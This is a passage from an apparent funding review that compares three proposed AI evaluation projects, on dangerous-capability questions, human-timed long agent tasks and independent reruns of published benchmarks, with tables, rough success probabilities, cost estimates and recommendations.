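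| | Oak | Pine | Willow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | A model may give dangerous help | Existing tests can't measure the most capable agents well | Published scores may be wrong |
| Threat | Misuse by attackers | Agents that can do long, harmful projects alone | Companies and governments relying on faulty tests |
| Method | Experts write and grade questions | Pay skilled people to attempt each task; record successes and failures | Run each test again with new software |
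| Models and access | Public models | Public models | Public models |
| Output | A score for each model | Tasks with measured times and full records of every attempt | Corrected scores and reasons for any change |
| User | "Policymakers" | METR, company teams and researchers who study long tasks | Benchmark owners and groups that cite their scores |
| Date | June 2027 | December 2027 | First results in March 2027 |
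| Nearest existing work | Government and company tests; SecureBio's reviews | METR's November 2026 tasks | Epoch AI's benchmark reviews |
| What the proposal would add | More questions | Measured times, if METR lacks them | New runs as well as a review of the questions |

All three plan to use public models, so none needs a company's permission. The six criteria distinguish them more clearly. The percentages are again guesses.

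| Criterion | Oak | Pine | Willow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result matters | Doubtful, because no decision depends on one more score | Yes, because people use time horizons to forecast what AI will do | Yes, if Willow chooses tests that affect decisions |
| Others will not produce it in time | 30% likely | 50% likely | 60% likely |
| Its assumptions differ from those of existing work | No; it assumes that answers to questions predict real help to an attacker | Partly; it replaces estimated times but still assumes that test tasks resemble real work | Yes, if it writes its own software |
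| The team has access or skill that others lack | No | Possibly, if it can recruit people for week-long tasks | Partly; its main advantage is having no stake in the original result |
| A named user would act on the result | 10% likely | 40% likely | 30% likely |
| A stated finding would end the project | Its scores rank models just as existing tests do | Experts' estimates prove as accurate as measured times in a pilot | The first ten reruns change no important conclusion |

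If Oak and Willow each have a 90% chance of finishing on time and Pine has a 60% chance, the chance that each produces something new that a user acts on is

- for Oak, 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.10 ≈ 3%
- for Pine, 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.40 = 12%
- for Willow, 0.60 × 0.90 × 0.30 ≈ 16%

#### Oak

A funder should turn Oak down. The British and American institutes were already testing biological and cyber capabilities in 2024, and their results show some limits of Oak's design. FedScoop reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse than human experts on biological research questions but sometimes beat them when it had specialised software. Oak's questions would not measure that difference. The model also completed 90% of the cyber tasks meant for non-experts and 36% of those at apprentice level, so a set of mostly easy items would soon have stopped distinguishing between models.

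Better design would fix some of this. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) recommends that benchmark builders define exactly what they want to measure, choose representative tasks, prepare for questions leaking into training data, and analyse models' errors. Oak could follow all this advice and still produce a score that nobody needs. Alder's trial with volunteers would give a company better evidence about whether a model helps an amateur.

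The verdict would change if a government institute or a company found that its current tests no longer worked for one threat, and agreed in writing to use Oak's tests in release decisions. If that raised the chance of a user acting from 10% to 60%, Oak would do as well as Willow.

#### Pine

Pine has a stronger case, but its work is expensive. To get about three successful attempts at each of 20 tasks, it might need six attempts per task if half of them fail. At an average of 40 hours per attempt and $150 an hour, that comes to

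20 × 6 × 40 × $150 = $720,000

on top of Pine's own salaries. The cost helps to explain why evaluators often estimate times instead. In another project, METR interviewed two leading contributors to a public contest in training a small language model quickly, and asked an AI model for its own estimate. Both methods suggested about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, though METR called the figure very uncertain. Pine should collect such estimates for its own tasks before anyone attempts them. If the estimates turn out to be accurate, later groups can save most of the money.

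Pine also needs to recruit widely. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin criticises METR for relying on a very small and biased sample of its peers, and for using tasks that differ from real work. For example, a computer scores every task, and none involves dealing with other agents. If Pine hired people from its own network to do similar tasks, it would measure their times precisely but would not answer either objection.

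OpenAI's figures for its own research suggest that the second objection is serious. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that in October, without human help, the company's agents completed 46% of tasks estimated to take two to four hours and 35% of those estimated to take four to eight. Eight months earlier, METR had put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 12 hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such data to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do in real work. The comparison is rough because the models, tasks and definitions of success all differ, and outsiders can't check OpenAI's data. But it gives Pine a good reason to take its tasks from real projects, including some where people have to judge the quality of the result.

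A funder should pay for a pilot of three or four tasks, but only after Pine has asked METR how it obtained the human times in its November update. If METR has already timed several people on most of its multi-day tasks and will share the records, Pine is largely redundant. Its chance of producing something new might fall from 50% to 10%, which would reduce its overall figure from 12% to about 2%. If METR only estimated most of those times, the full project could be worth its cost. Hazel could also use Pine's tasks, since it needs realistic tasks of more than eight hours, and could then concentrate on monitoring. It would still need some tasks of its own so that a flaw in Pine's would not spoil its whole result.

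#### Willow

Willow is the best of the three on these guesses, and probably the cheapest. Epoch AI does the most similar work, but reviewing a benchmark and rerunning it find different errors. A reviewer who reads the questions can find a wrong answer key, and an analyst with the published scores can find a wrong conclusion drawn from them. Neither would notice that the original software had cut off a model's answers too early, but a new run with separate software could reveal it.

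Willow's main weakness is that its work is easy to automate. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis shows that one person with AI assistance can already do part of it, and other people may soon rerun any test whose tasks and code are public. Willow should therefore begin with tests that companies cite when they release a model, and focus on working out why results differ. It can't check scores from unreleased models unless a company agrees to run Willow's software, so its first reports should cover only models that anyone can use.

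A funder should support Willow for six months and agree in advance to publish every result, including those that confirm the original result. Willow should not accept money from the owners of the tests it checks, and it should run at least part of each test outside Inspect. The funder should reverse the decision if Epoch AI's reviewers already rerun the same tests with their own software and plan to continue. That could reduce the chance that Willow adds something new from 60% to 15% and lower its overall figure to about 4%. Willow's people might then do more good by joining Epoch AI.
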